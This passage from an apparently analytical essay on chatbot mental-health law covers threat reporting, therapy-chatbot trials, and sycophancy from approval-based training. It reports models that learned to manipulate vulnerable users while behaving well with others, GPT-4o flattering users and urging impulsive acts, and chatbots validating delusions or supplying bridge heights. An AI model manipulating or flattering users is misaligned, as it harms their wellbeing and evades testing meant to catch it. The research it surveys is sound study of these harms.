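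In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found a problem closer to Dale's by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious. Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, like Dale's complaint, for example by helping to write a farewell note.

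Detecting that a user is in danger also doesn't help if the company fails to act. In October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that guardrails in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers weren't working as promised, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. The most relevant failure here is that the suicide safeguards for teenagers did not alert parents, as Chakarian (2026) describes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

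### Predicting who will act

Clinicians have studied their own predictions for decades, with discouraging results. Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner (1993) followed psychiatric emergency patients for six months. Of the patients whose clinicians had worried about violence, 53% became violent, compared with 36% of similar patients whose clinicians had not. The clinicians did only a little better than chance, even though they had met the patients.

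Predictions of suicide are no better. Matthew Large and colleagues (2016) combined 37 studies that had sorted psychiatric patients by risk and followed them for an average of about five years. Around one in twenty of the high-risk patients died by suicide, and roughly half of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups.

Algorithms still cannot reliably identify who is in danger. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 review of 53 studies, found that they identified 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the rest. But in a population where these outcomes are rare, only about 0.1% of the people flagged would be true cases.

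Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of whether chat logs predict violence. Chat logs might predict it better than medical records do, since people tell chatbots things they hide from doctors, and a chatbot can ask what someone meant. But Lior is right to doubt that moderators who aren't clinicians will outperform clinicians.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,200 of 1.2 billion users are planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,188 of the planners and about 1.2 million harmless people, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be right. No published detector is known to predict violence that well.

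The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If one in a million users is planning violence, the share of other users a detector wrongly flags matters far more than the share of planners it catches. Catching 100% of planners instead of 99% would identify 12 more of them, while halving the false alarms would spare about 600,000 people from being wrongly flagged.

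A company would not send all these flags to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff read flagged conversations in context and escalate a limited number for closer investigation. Suppose reviewers keep 99% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones. About 1,176 planners and 12,000 harmless users would remain, so about 9% of the reports would identify actual planners.

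| Assumptions | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,176 | 12,000 | 9% |
| 12,000 users are planning violence, not 1,200 | 11,761 | 12,000 | 49% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.01%, not 0.1% | 1,176 | 1,200 | 49% |
| Reviewers keep 10% of the false flags, not 1% | 1,176 | 120,000 | 1% |
| The detector catches 50% of planners, and reviewers keep 80% of those | 480 | 12,000 | 4% |

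The original assumptions are generous. They imply that nearly every planner writes something revealing, although many would not. They also treat the reviewers' mistakes as unrelated to the detector's, but both read the same words, and the harmless messages that fool software are often the ones that sound most like threats. Reviewing 1.2 million flags at ten minutes each would take 5,000 people a full working week. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that couldn't keep up.

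OpenAI actually makes far fewer reports, with just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). A company can limit false reports by reporting only the most alarming cases, but it then misses more users who are in danger.

### What false alarms cost

A mediocre detector is good enough for a crisis protocol, because showing users a hotline number they don't need does little harm, but the same detector could be unacceptable as a trigger for calling the police.

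A police visit can be dangerous. The Washington Post counted fatal police shootings in the United States from 2015 to 2024 and found signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. Most welfare checks end safely, but 12,000 unnecessary ones would impose a serious risk on people who had only been talking to a chatbot.

Even a report that police take seriously can be hard to judge afterward. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Brazilian police arrested him. Rijo reports that he spent 54 days in custody and, after his release, had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) reports that a court released him because the investigation was running late, not because it had cleared him. His lawyer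 denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. In *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), experts stress the need to examine whole conversations. OpenAI cites the case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. The referral may have saved a child's life, but the arrest alone doesn't establish that.

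Some people will stop confiding if they think a stranger may read their messages. No study seems to have measured this for chatbots, but Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by almost 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert might have reached somebody who could help her, but someone who hides suicidal thoughts from her therapist might well hide them from a chatbot that sends alerts.

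Reporting also gives governments information they never asked for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. The company's voluntary referrals in the next quarter alone outnumbered these requests. A legal duty to search would raise a constitutional problem. A private company may generally search its own service without a warrant, but if a statute required it to search, a court could treat it as an agent of the government and exclude the evidence it found.

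A company can respond in milder ways than calling the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will soon be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. This would only annoy a mistakenly flagged crime novelist, but like the interruptions in Canada's bill, it would not stop a determined attacker.

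### What the company knew, and what it should have known

The 1976 rule for therapists covers what a therapist knew and what she should have known. A law for AI companies could do the same, or it could cover only what the company knew.

If the duty depends on what the company knew, a court can check its records to see who read the messages and what they decided. Knowledge is then fairly easy to prove, and the duty applies only where a person has already made a judgment. Lior admits that this rule tempts companies to monitor less, which they could do by employing fewer reviewers or by raising the threshold at which software sends them messages.

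An automated flag should not count as knowledge, since 999 flags in a thousand are wrong in the worked example. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence, but weaker than they seem. If the detector's errors were independent, a second flag would raise the chance that the user is a planner from one in a thousand to about one in two. But the errors aren't independent, because whatever made the detector flag the novelist once will make it do so again. Google allegedly had 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account. Those flags are a strong reason to have someone read the account, but they don't prove what that person would have concluded.

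A duty based on what a company should have known keeps it from benefiting by not checking whether users are in danger. Sometimes the evidence is easy to find. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT had encouraged a Canadian man's delusions. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) shows that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that conversation. A jury could reasonably ask why a company with such tools hadn't acted on their results.

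For violence, though, juries are likely to apply this standard with hindsight. After an attack, the victim's lawyer can search the attacker's messages and find the one that looks like a warning. The jury won't see the thousands of similar messages from people who hurt nobody. A company that could be sued for each miss, but hardly ever for a false alarm, would report far too much. Banks already do. American financial institutions must report suspicious transactions and are immune from suits over the reports, and they filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by a bankers' group, which wants fewer reporting rules, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports.

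A better rule would treat the two kinds of failure separately. The company would have to run a reasonable detection system, test it and employ enough reviewers, and a regulator could penalize it for failing to do so even if nobody was hurt. A victim could sue over a threat that a reviewer read and mishandled, or one the company missed because it deliberately stopped looking. A victim could not sue over a message that a reasonable system overlooked. If nobody had read Dale's remark about the bar, Boyd would have no claim under this rule unless the company had neglected its system.

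### What data would settle the question

OpenAI could answer much of this from its own records. Rijo points out that the company hasn't published how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but OpenAI hasn't committed to including particular figures. Facebook set a poor precedent for this kind of disclosure. In 2017 it began using software to find suicidal users, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote a year later that it had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people. The company does not appear to have published how many of them were really in danger.

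The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found evidence of a real plan, such as a weapon and a chosen target. Missed cases are harder to count. Reading 600 random conversations worked for Ash because suicide and self-harm came up in one of every hundred. If planners are one in a million, an auditor who read the messages of about three million users would expect to find three. A more practical method would be to start with people who have committed attacks, find out which used a chatbot, and check whether the company's system had flagged them beforehand.

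A company that plans to report more users could also measure how the change affects users' willingness to confide. It could announce the change in some countries several months before others, then compare how often users in each group mention suicide. A fall could mean either that fewer people were suicidal or that fewer were admitting it, so researchers would also need to survey users about what they had decided not to type.

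## Whether people who confide in chatbots end up better or worse

Even a company that could detect every user in danger wouldn't know whether talking to its assistant was helping them. Each legal proposal rests partly on a guess about whether these conversations help. A ban on AI therapy makes most sense if they do more harm than good, and a light rule if they mostly help. In randomized trials, which provide the best evidence, chatbots built for therapy have done fairly well, at least compared with no treatment, while general-purpose assistants have shown little lasting effect, good or bad. But none of these trials set out to study people in a suicidal crisis, who are the main concern of the new laws.

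### Chatbots built for therapy

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot immediately, and the rest went on a waiting list.

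After eight weeks, depressed people using the therapy chatbot Therabot scored an average of 7.9 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, while those on a waiting list scored 4.2 points lower. On other scales, anxiety fell by 3.2 points among users compared with 1.1 on the waiting list, and concerns about weight fell by 10.2 compared with 3.7. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average. That is accurate for Therabot's users, but people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without the chatbot.

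A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting no treatment and may put off looking for help elsewhere. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends larger trials in which the comparison group gets some other treatment or activity. It points out that the people in Therabot's eating disorder group were at high risk but had no established disorder, although Dartmouth's announcement describes them as diagnosed.

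Staff also read Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial is therefore better evidence for supervised chatbots than for those released without supervision. Supervision may not take much work in a small group. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of another chatbot, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and didn't need to contact anyone.

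The wider evidence that chatbots help is stronger for depression than for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Eight studies that measured anxiety found essentially no effect on it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a well-being app helped people over a semester, but can't rule out that some of the benefit came from feeling supported rather than from what the app taught.

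Results outside a trial could easily be worse. Therabot prompted its users every day, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people use digital mental health programs much less in ordinary life than in trials.

### General-purpose assistants

Laws like Illinois's remove therapy apps but probably don't affect ChatGPT, so it would be useful to know which of the two helps more. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, one group used a therapy app called ChatMind, another talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third did neither.

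Depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both are below the roughly 3.3 points that researchers usually regard as a meaningful change for a patient. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots did about equally well, but the trial was so small that either could be moderately better than the other. In one set of figures in the paper, 37% of participants dropped out, and in another, 52% did.

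A much larger British trial found no lasting benefit from discussing personal problems with a chatbot. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterward, but the groups were doing equally well two to three weeks later. By then, roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group had become noticeably more depressed or anxious.

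In the same trial, 75.6% of the people who discussed a problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems. This may matter more to courts than the result on well-being, because a company will find it harder to argue that bad advice made no difference if most people follow its chatbot's advice. The advice was rarely dangerous. The researchers' software blocked potentially harmful replies to 22 participants, or about 1%.

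One conversation can't show what happens when someone comes back every night, as Dale does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed the 2,028 Britons from the AISI survey for four weeks. Each talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant, and randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional or political subjects.

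After a month of daily conversations with the model, people who talked about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model just once, so the emotional conversations probably failed to help rather than caused harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily and single-conversation groups.

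The friendlier models made people more attached without improving their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that can precede dependence. The pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional subjects with a friendly model, with about one extra case for every 11 people. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and most of these people were presumably fine.

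### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known study of whether chatbots make people lonelier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. According to the paper's revised abstract, neither the mode nor the subject of conversation significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

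Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may have more time and reason to chat. The study also can't show whether participants would have been better off without ChatGPT, because all of them used it. The average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day on it and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the study includes hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

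Two other experiments had better comparison groups. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) found that texting a randomly chosen stranger reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This is a good reason to encourage people to talk to each other, but it doesn't help someone who has nobody to text late at night.

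Longer studies are less reassuring, though they rely on correlations. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported feeling more isolated on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people seemed to turn to chatbots but did not seem to become more disconnected as a result.

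Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later for *Living with AI Companions*. Those who were still heavily involved with their characters had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers think the characters displaced human company. That is plausible, but they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so the data would look the same if people had become depressed that year, stopped seeing friends and started chatting more. The estimated effects were also very small.

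### Delusions

Some people have reportedly lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues reviewed media reports and earlier research on this subject in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots may reinforce delusional thinking*, they concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. The journalist Rachel Sim reports that the reviewers also want users and clinicians to help design safeguards. Morrin's earlier paper, *Delusions by design?*, left open whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who wasn't already vulnerable to it.

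Case reports cover fewer people in greater detail. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. The delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, gone back to prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

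The logs are unusually good evidence because psychiatrists rarely get to read what somebody told a patient as she became ill. In them, the chatbot agreed with her when a sensible friend would have objected, so it made things worse in at least that sense. But the logs can't show that she would have stayed well without it, since stimulants can cause psychosis on their own.

Case reports cannot show how often chatbots cause psychosis. Roughly 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 300,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users would develop one each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would probably talk to it about their delusions. To show that chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to find more new cases among users than among similar people who don't use them.

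Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the medical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose use of chatbots seemed potentially harmful, with delusions among the problems. The true number is surely higher, because most doctors had no reason to ask about chatbots. But the notes can't show whether chatbot use caused the problems.

### Replies to people in crisis

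Researchers can write the user's messages themselves to test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) did this in two experiments. In one, they described people with various mental illnesses and asked models, for example, how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The models' answers showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression.

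Researchers sent chatbots messages from imaginary users with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. One user had just lost his job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters, and some chatbots told him. Human therapists replied appropriately to such messages 93% of the time, general models less than 80%, and commercial therapy chatbots about half.

These scores are out of date. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 followed its guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The Transluce simulations of August 2026 are a better guide to current models. Many of the remaining failures in those simulations came from practical requests similar to the bridge question.

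A high score also shows only that clinicians, or software imitating them, approved of the reply, not that the user was safer afterward. A model could offer sympathy, ask about suicide and recommend a hotline, as the graders wanted, and the user could still close the app without calling. Tests also reward different things, so a company can advertise whichever one suits it. *CARE-MH* (2026) is an attempt at a unified, reproducible way to test mental health models, but no test has yet become standard.

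### Why nobody knows the net effect

A growing number of court cases involve people who died after confiding in a chatbot, but there is no comparable record of people who would have died without one. The closest evidence is a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Some of them may be right, but people who still use a product are likely to think well of it, and the survey would have missed anyone harmed so badly that they had stopped using Replika or died.

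An ordinary trial can't settle the matter because suicide is too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two annual rates, p₁ and p₂, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.84(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If nine people in 100,000 normally die by suicide in a year, and a chatbot halved that rate, a trial would need about 520,000 people in each group to detect the effect. If the chatbot reduced the rate by a tenth, the trial would need more than 16 million in each group. The Therabot trial had 210 people in all. Trials of people at high risk could be much smaller, but researchers are most reluctant to leave those people alone with a chatbot.

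Only the largest AI companies have enough users to study whether a safeguard prevents deaths. They could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users some months before the rest and compare deaths in the two groups, but they would need death records, which few people would want a chatbot company to see. It would also be hard to justify delaying a safeguard that the company already believed would save lives.

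Studies without random assignment are cheaper, but people who confide in chatbots differ from those who don't. Many were unwell before they started. Some start because a relationship or a course of therapy has ended, and stop when things improve. These differences would make chatbots look harmful even if chatbots had no effect.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Kuta and colleagues collected their data with GPT-4o in late 2024 and early 2025, and their paper appeared in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT. The British advice trial and the OpenAI and MIT study also used GPT-4o. A newer model could be safer in a crisis but more tempting to talk to for hours, so current models may be better or worse for users than these results suggest.

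### What each legal view would need to find

| View | Finding that would favor it | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Only licensed or approved providers may offer therapy | Unsupervised therapy chatbots do more harm than whatever people would use instead | Supervised Therabot beat a waiting list; ChatMind and ChatGPT did about equally well |
| Duty to warn or protect | Alerts prevent more deaths than they cause by discouraging people from confiding | None for chatbots |
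| Disclosure and crisis rules | Referrals get people to safety, and ordinary conversations do little harm | Koko's automated exchange raised reported use of crisis services; trials lasting weeks found little harm |
| Product liability | Some designs are much more dangerous than others that would work as well | Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier models increased attachment without improving health |
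| Duty of loyalty | Features that keep people using a chatbot leave them worse off | Heavy users do worse, but perhaps because they were already unhappy |
| No new duties | People do worse when a law or a cautious company takes their chatbot away | None that measures health |

State laws could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm in Illinois, before and after its ban, with those in similar states without one. They would probably find no difference, because people in Illinois can still use general assistants. To study general assistants, researchers would need one state to restrict them while its neighbors did not, and people in that state could get around the restriction with software that hides their location.

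## How each duty would change the way models are trained

A company could comply with most of the proposed duties without retraining its model. It could show a hotline number, stop calling its product a therapist and hire people to read flagged conversations, and the assistant would answer users exactly as it does now. Its answers depend mostly on which replies the developer rewarded in training, and developers have tended to reward replies that people like.

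### How approval enters training

The developer first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good replies written by people or other models. The model can then hold a conversation. To improve it further, the developer needs a way to score its replies. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, so the developer asks people which replies they prefer.

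Engineers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score. If d is reply A's score minus reply B's, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The chatbot then answers many new messages, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters' choices and users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are both approval signals, meaning measures of whether people liked a reply.

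Training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The formula then gives a d of about 0.2. Developers normally penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior. If b is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(d/b). With b at 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, so a chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often would give the agreeable one 98% of the time. Real training isn't ideal, and other signals can counteract this effect, but the chatbot can still become much more agreeable than its raters are.

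Raters also have to judge replies before they can know the effects. A rater who reads a sympathetic reply to a man angry at his supervisor doesn't hear the supervisor's side or learn how the man was doing a month later.

### The first evidence of sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that this kind of training encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own good. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. An assistant might, for example, abandon a correct answer because the user doubted it. In the human comparisons that developers train on, people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views, other things being equal. Both people and reward models sometimes rated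 a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on approval from simulated users, some of them in therapy-style conversations. The models learned to manipulate users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The "small hit of meth" example that Illinois cited in support of its ban came from this research, so it is evidence of what training on approval can produce rather than of what a commercial therapy app has told a customer.

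Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. But the 2% result is a problem for any law that relies on testing, because a company could test its chatbot on typical users and find nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and filtering out bad replies. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

### The GPT-4o update

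OpenAI ran into the same problem with an update to GPT-4o that it released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines many reward signals in training, including whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

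OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

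By Sunday, April 27, GPT‑4o's sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it added that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch even if users liked the model, that sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, and that volunteers would try some models early.

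OpenAI fixed this within days without a law requiring it, which opponents of new duties can cite. But the flattery was so blatant that users mocked it, and a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in place for months. OpenAI had released the update because customers approved of it. The company also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

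### What flattery does to a quarrel

Flattery can make people treat each other worse, even when it feels pleasant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 11 models, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

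They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people were randomly assigned either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree, and discussed a real quarrel of their own with it for eight rounds.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of about 10%. Both effects were two to three times as large among people who had only read a reply. The sycophantic chatbot may have had these effects because it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

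People still rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained on their ratings would therefore have made its model more sycophantic.

The experiments measured people's intentions, not whether they apologized. They also had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so part of the difference could be due to the other chatbot pressing people to make up. Still, the effects remained after controlling for personality and attitudes toward AI. That is a reason to doubt laws like New York's that ban flattery only for minors, because adults like Dale are susceptible too.

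These were 2025 models, and developers have since learned more about reducing the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten common failures, including sycophancy. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, including in multi-turn audits, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Cost is therefore a poor reason to leave a model sycophantic, at least where a benchmark can measure the problem.

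### Scoring a reply on welfare as well

Suppose Dale writes about the insurance money and, a few minutes later, asks the assistant to make his complaint angrier. In reply A, the assistant rewrites the complaint and adds that Curtis Boyd deserves to lose his own job. In reply B, it rewrites the complaint, warns that one accusation will be hard to prove, and asks what Dale meant about the insurance. In reply C, it gives him a hotline number and ends the conversation. The developer gives each reply two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much Dale would like it and one for how good it would be for him.

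| Reply | Approval | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A: agrees and sharpens the attack | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B: helps, warns and asks | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C: gives a hotline number and stops | 0.2 | 0.85 |

If w is the weight on welfare, the total score is

(1 − w) × approval + w × welfare

If w is the weight that training gives to users' welfare, reply A scores 0.9 − 0.6w and reply B scores 0.6 + 0.2w, so B scores higher than A only when w exceeds 0.375. A developer that set w at 0.3 could truthfully advertise that it trains for users' welfare, but its assistant would still learn to give reply A.

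More weight on welfare isn't always better. When w passes about 0.89, reply C scores higher than reply B, because the scorer rated a hotline as slightly safer than a conversation. A company that trained mainly to avoid lawsuits could end up with a weight that high.

The accuracy of the welfare score matters as much as its weight. If the scorer judged the question about the insurance money intrusive and gave reply B only 0.5 for welfare, the welfare weight would have to be above 0.6 for B to beat A, so a developer that had set the weight at 0.5 would again be rewarding flattery.

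### Who would score welfare, and when

A developer can measure a user's approval of a reply in seconds, but the effect on the user's life may take months to appear. By then the developer can't easily tell which of several hundred replies made a difference, or whether the user feels better for another reason, such as a new job.

Clinicians can grade replies immediately, but they often disagree, and their approval doesn't show that a reply helped. A model can grade millions of replies against written principles, which is cheap and consistent but spreads any mistake in the principles just as widely. Developers can also ask users later whether they are satisfied, which would catch advice that people soon regret. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction seems closest to this approach. But even a year later, a user's satisfaction doesn't show that the advice helped. A man who stopped speaking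 to his sister because a chatbot encouraged him to might be satisfied, since he can't know how things would have gone if they had made up.

Scorers also need some idea of a good life. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as good, which it usually is, but a woman whose partner hits her may be better off leaving. They acknowledge that their human comparison answers probably reflect American norms, and they don't claim to define how a model should behave. A Catholic marriage counselor and a secular one could reasonably grade the same advice about divorce differently. A developer could adjust the welfare score to each user's values, but if it went too far, the score would again measure only approval.

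### What each duty would change

The duties differ a great deal in how far they reach into this process.

| Duty | What a company would probably change first | Effect on what the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| License or title restriction | Marketing, and a filter that blocks claims to hold a license | Small, unless the company trains the model to avoid emotional subjects |
| Duty to warn or protect | Monitoring and human review | Small, with some risk that the model learns to steer away from threats |
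| Disclosure and crisis referral | Notices and a filter that adds a hotline number | Small |
| Further intervention, as in Oregon | Tests of long conversations | Moderate |
| Ban on flattery or fostering dependence | Tests for sycophancy | Direct |
| Product liability | Testing before release, and records for court | Potentially large, but only through fear of damages |
| Duty of loyalty | Use of engagement data | Direct |
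| No new duties | Nothing | Depends on customers and on the company |

A title restriction mostly changes advertising. A ban on unlicensed therapy could change training more, but perhaps for the worse, because the easiest way to make sure nobody calls an assistant a therapist is to train it to change the subject when users are upset. FDA review would add real tests, but it would have to keep up with updates as frequent as the five major ones OpenAI made to GPT-4o in its first year.

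A duty to warn applies mainly to the software and staff that watch the conversation. It could still affect training, because a company that is liable only for threats its employees have read would prefer not to receive clear ones. It might therefore train its assistant not to ask Dale what he meant by making Boyd "feel what this is like", although a good therapist would ask.

Notices and hotline numbers require no training, because a separate program can add them. Oregon's rule about users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts is more demanding, because the company has to find out how its model behaves after many messages.

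Bans on flattery directly target the training objective, but a regulator needs a way to check compliance. It could describe the same quarrel to an assistant twice, once as Dale and once as Boyd. An assistant that told both men they were entirely in the right would have flattered at least one of them. The regulator wouldn't need to see the company's reward signals or decide who was actually at fault. The test would also show whether a deployer had rented a sycophantic model.

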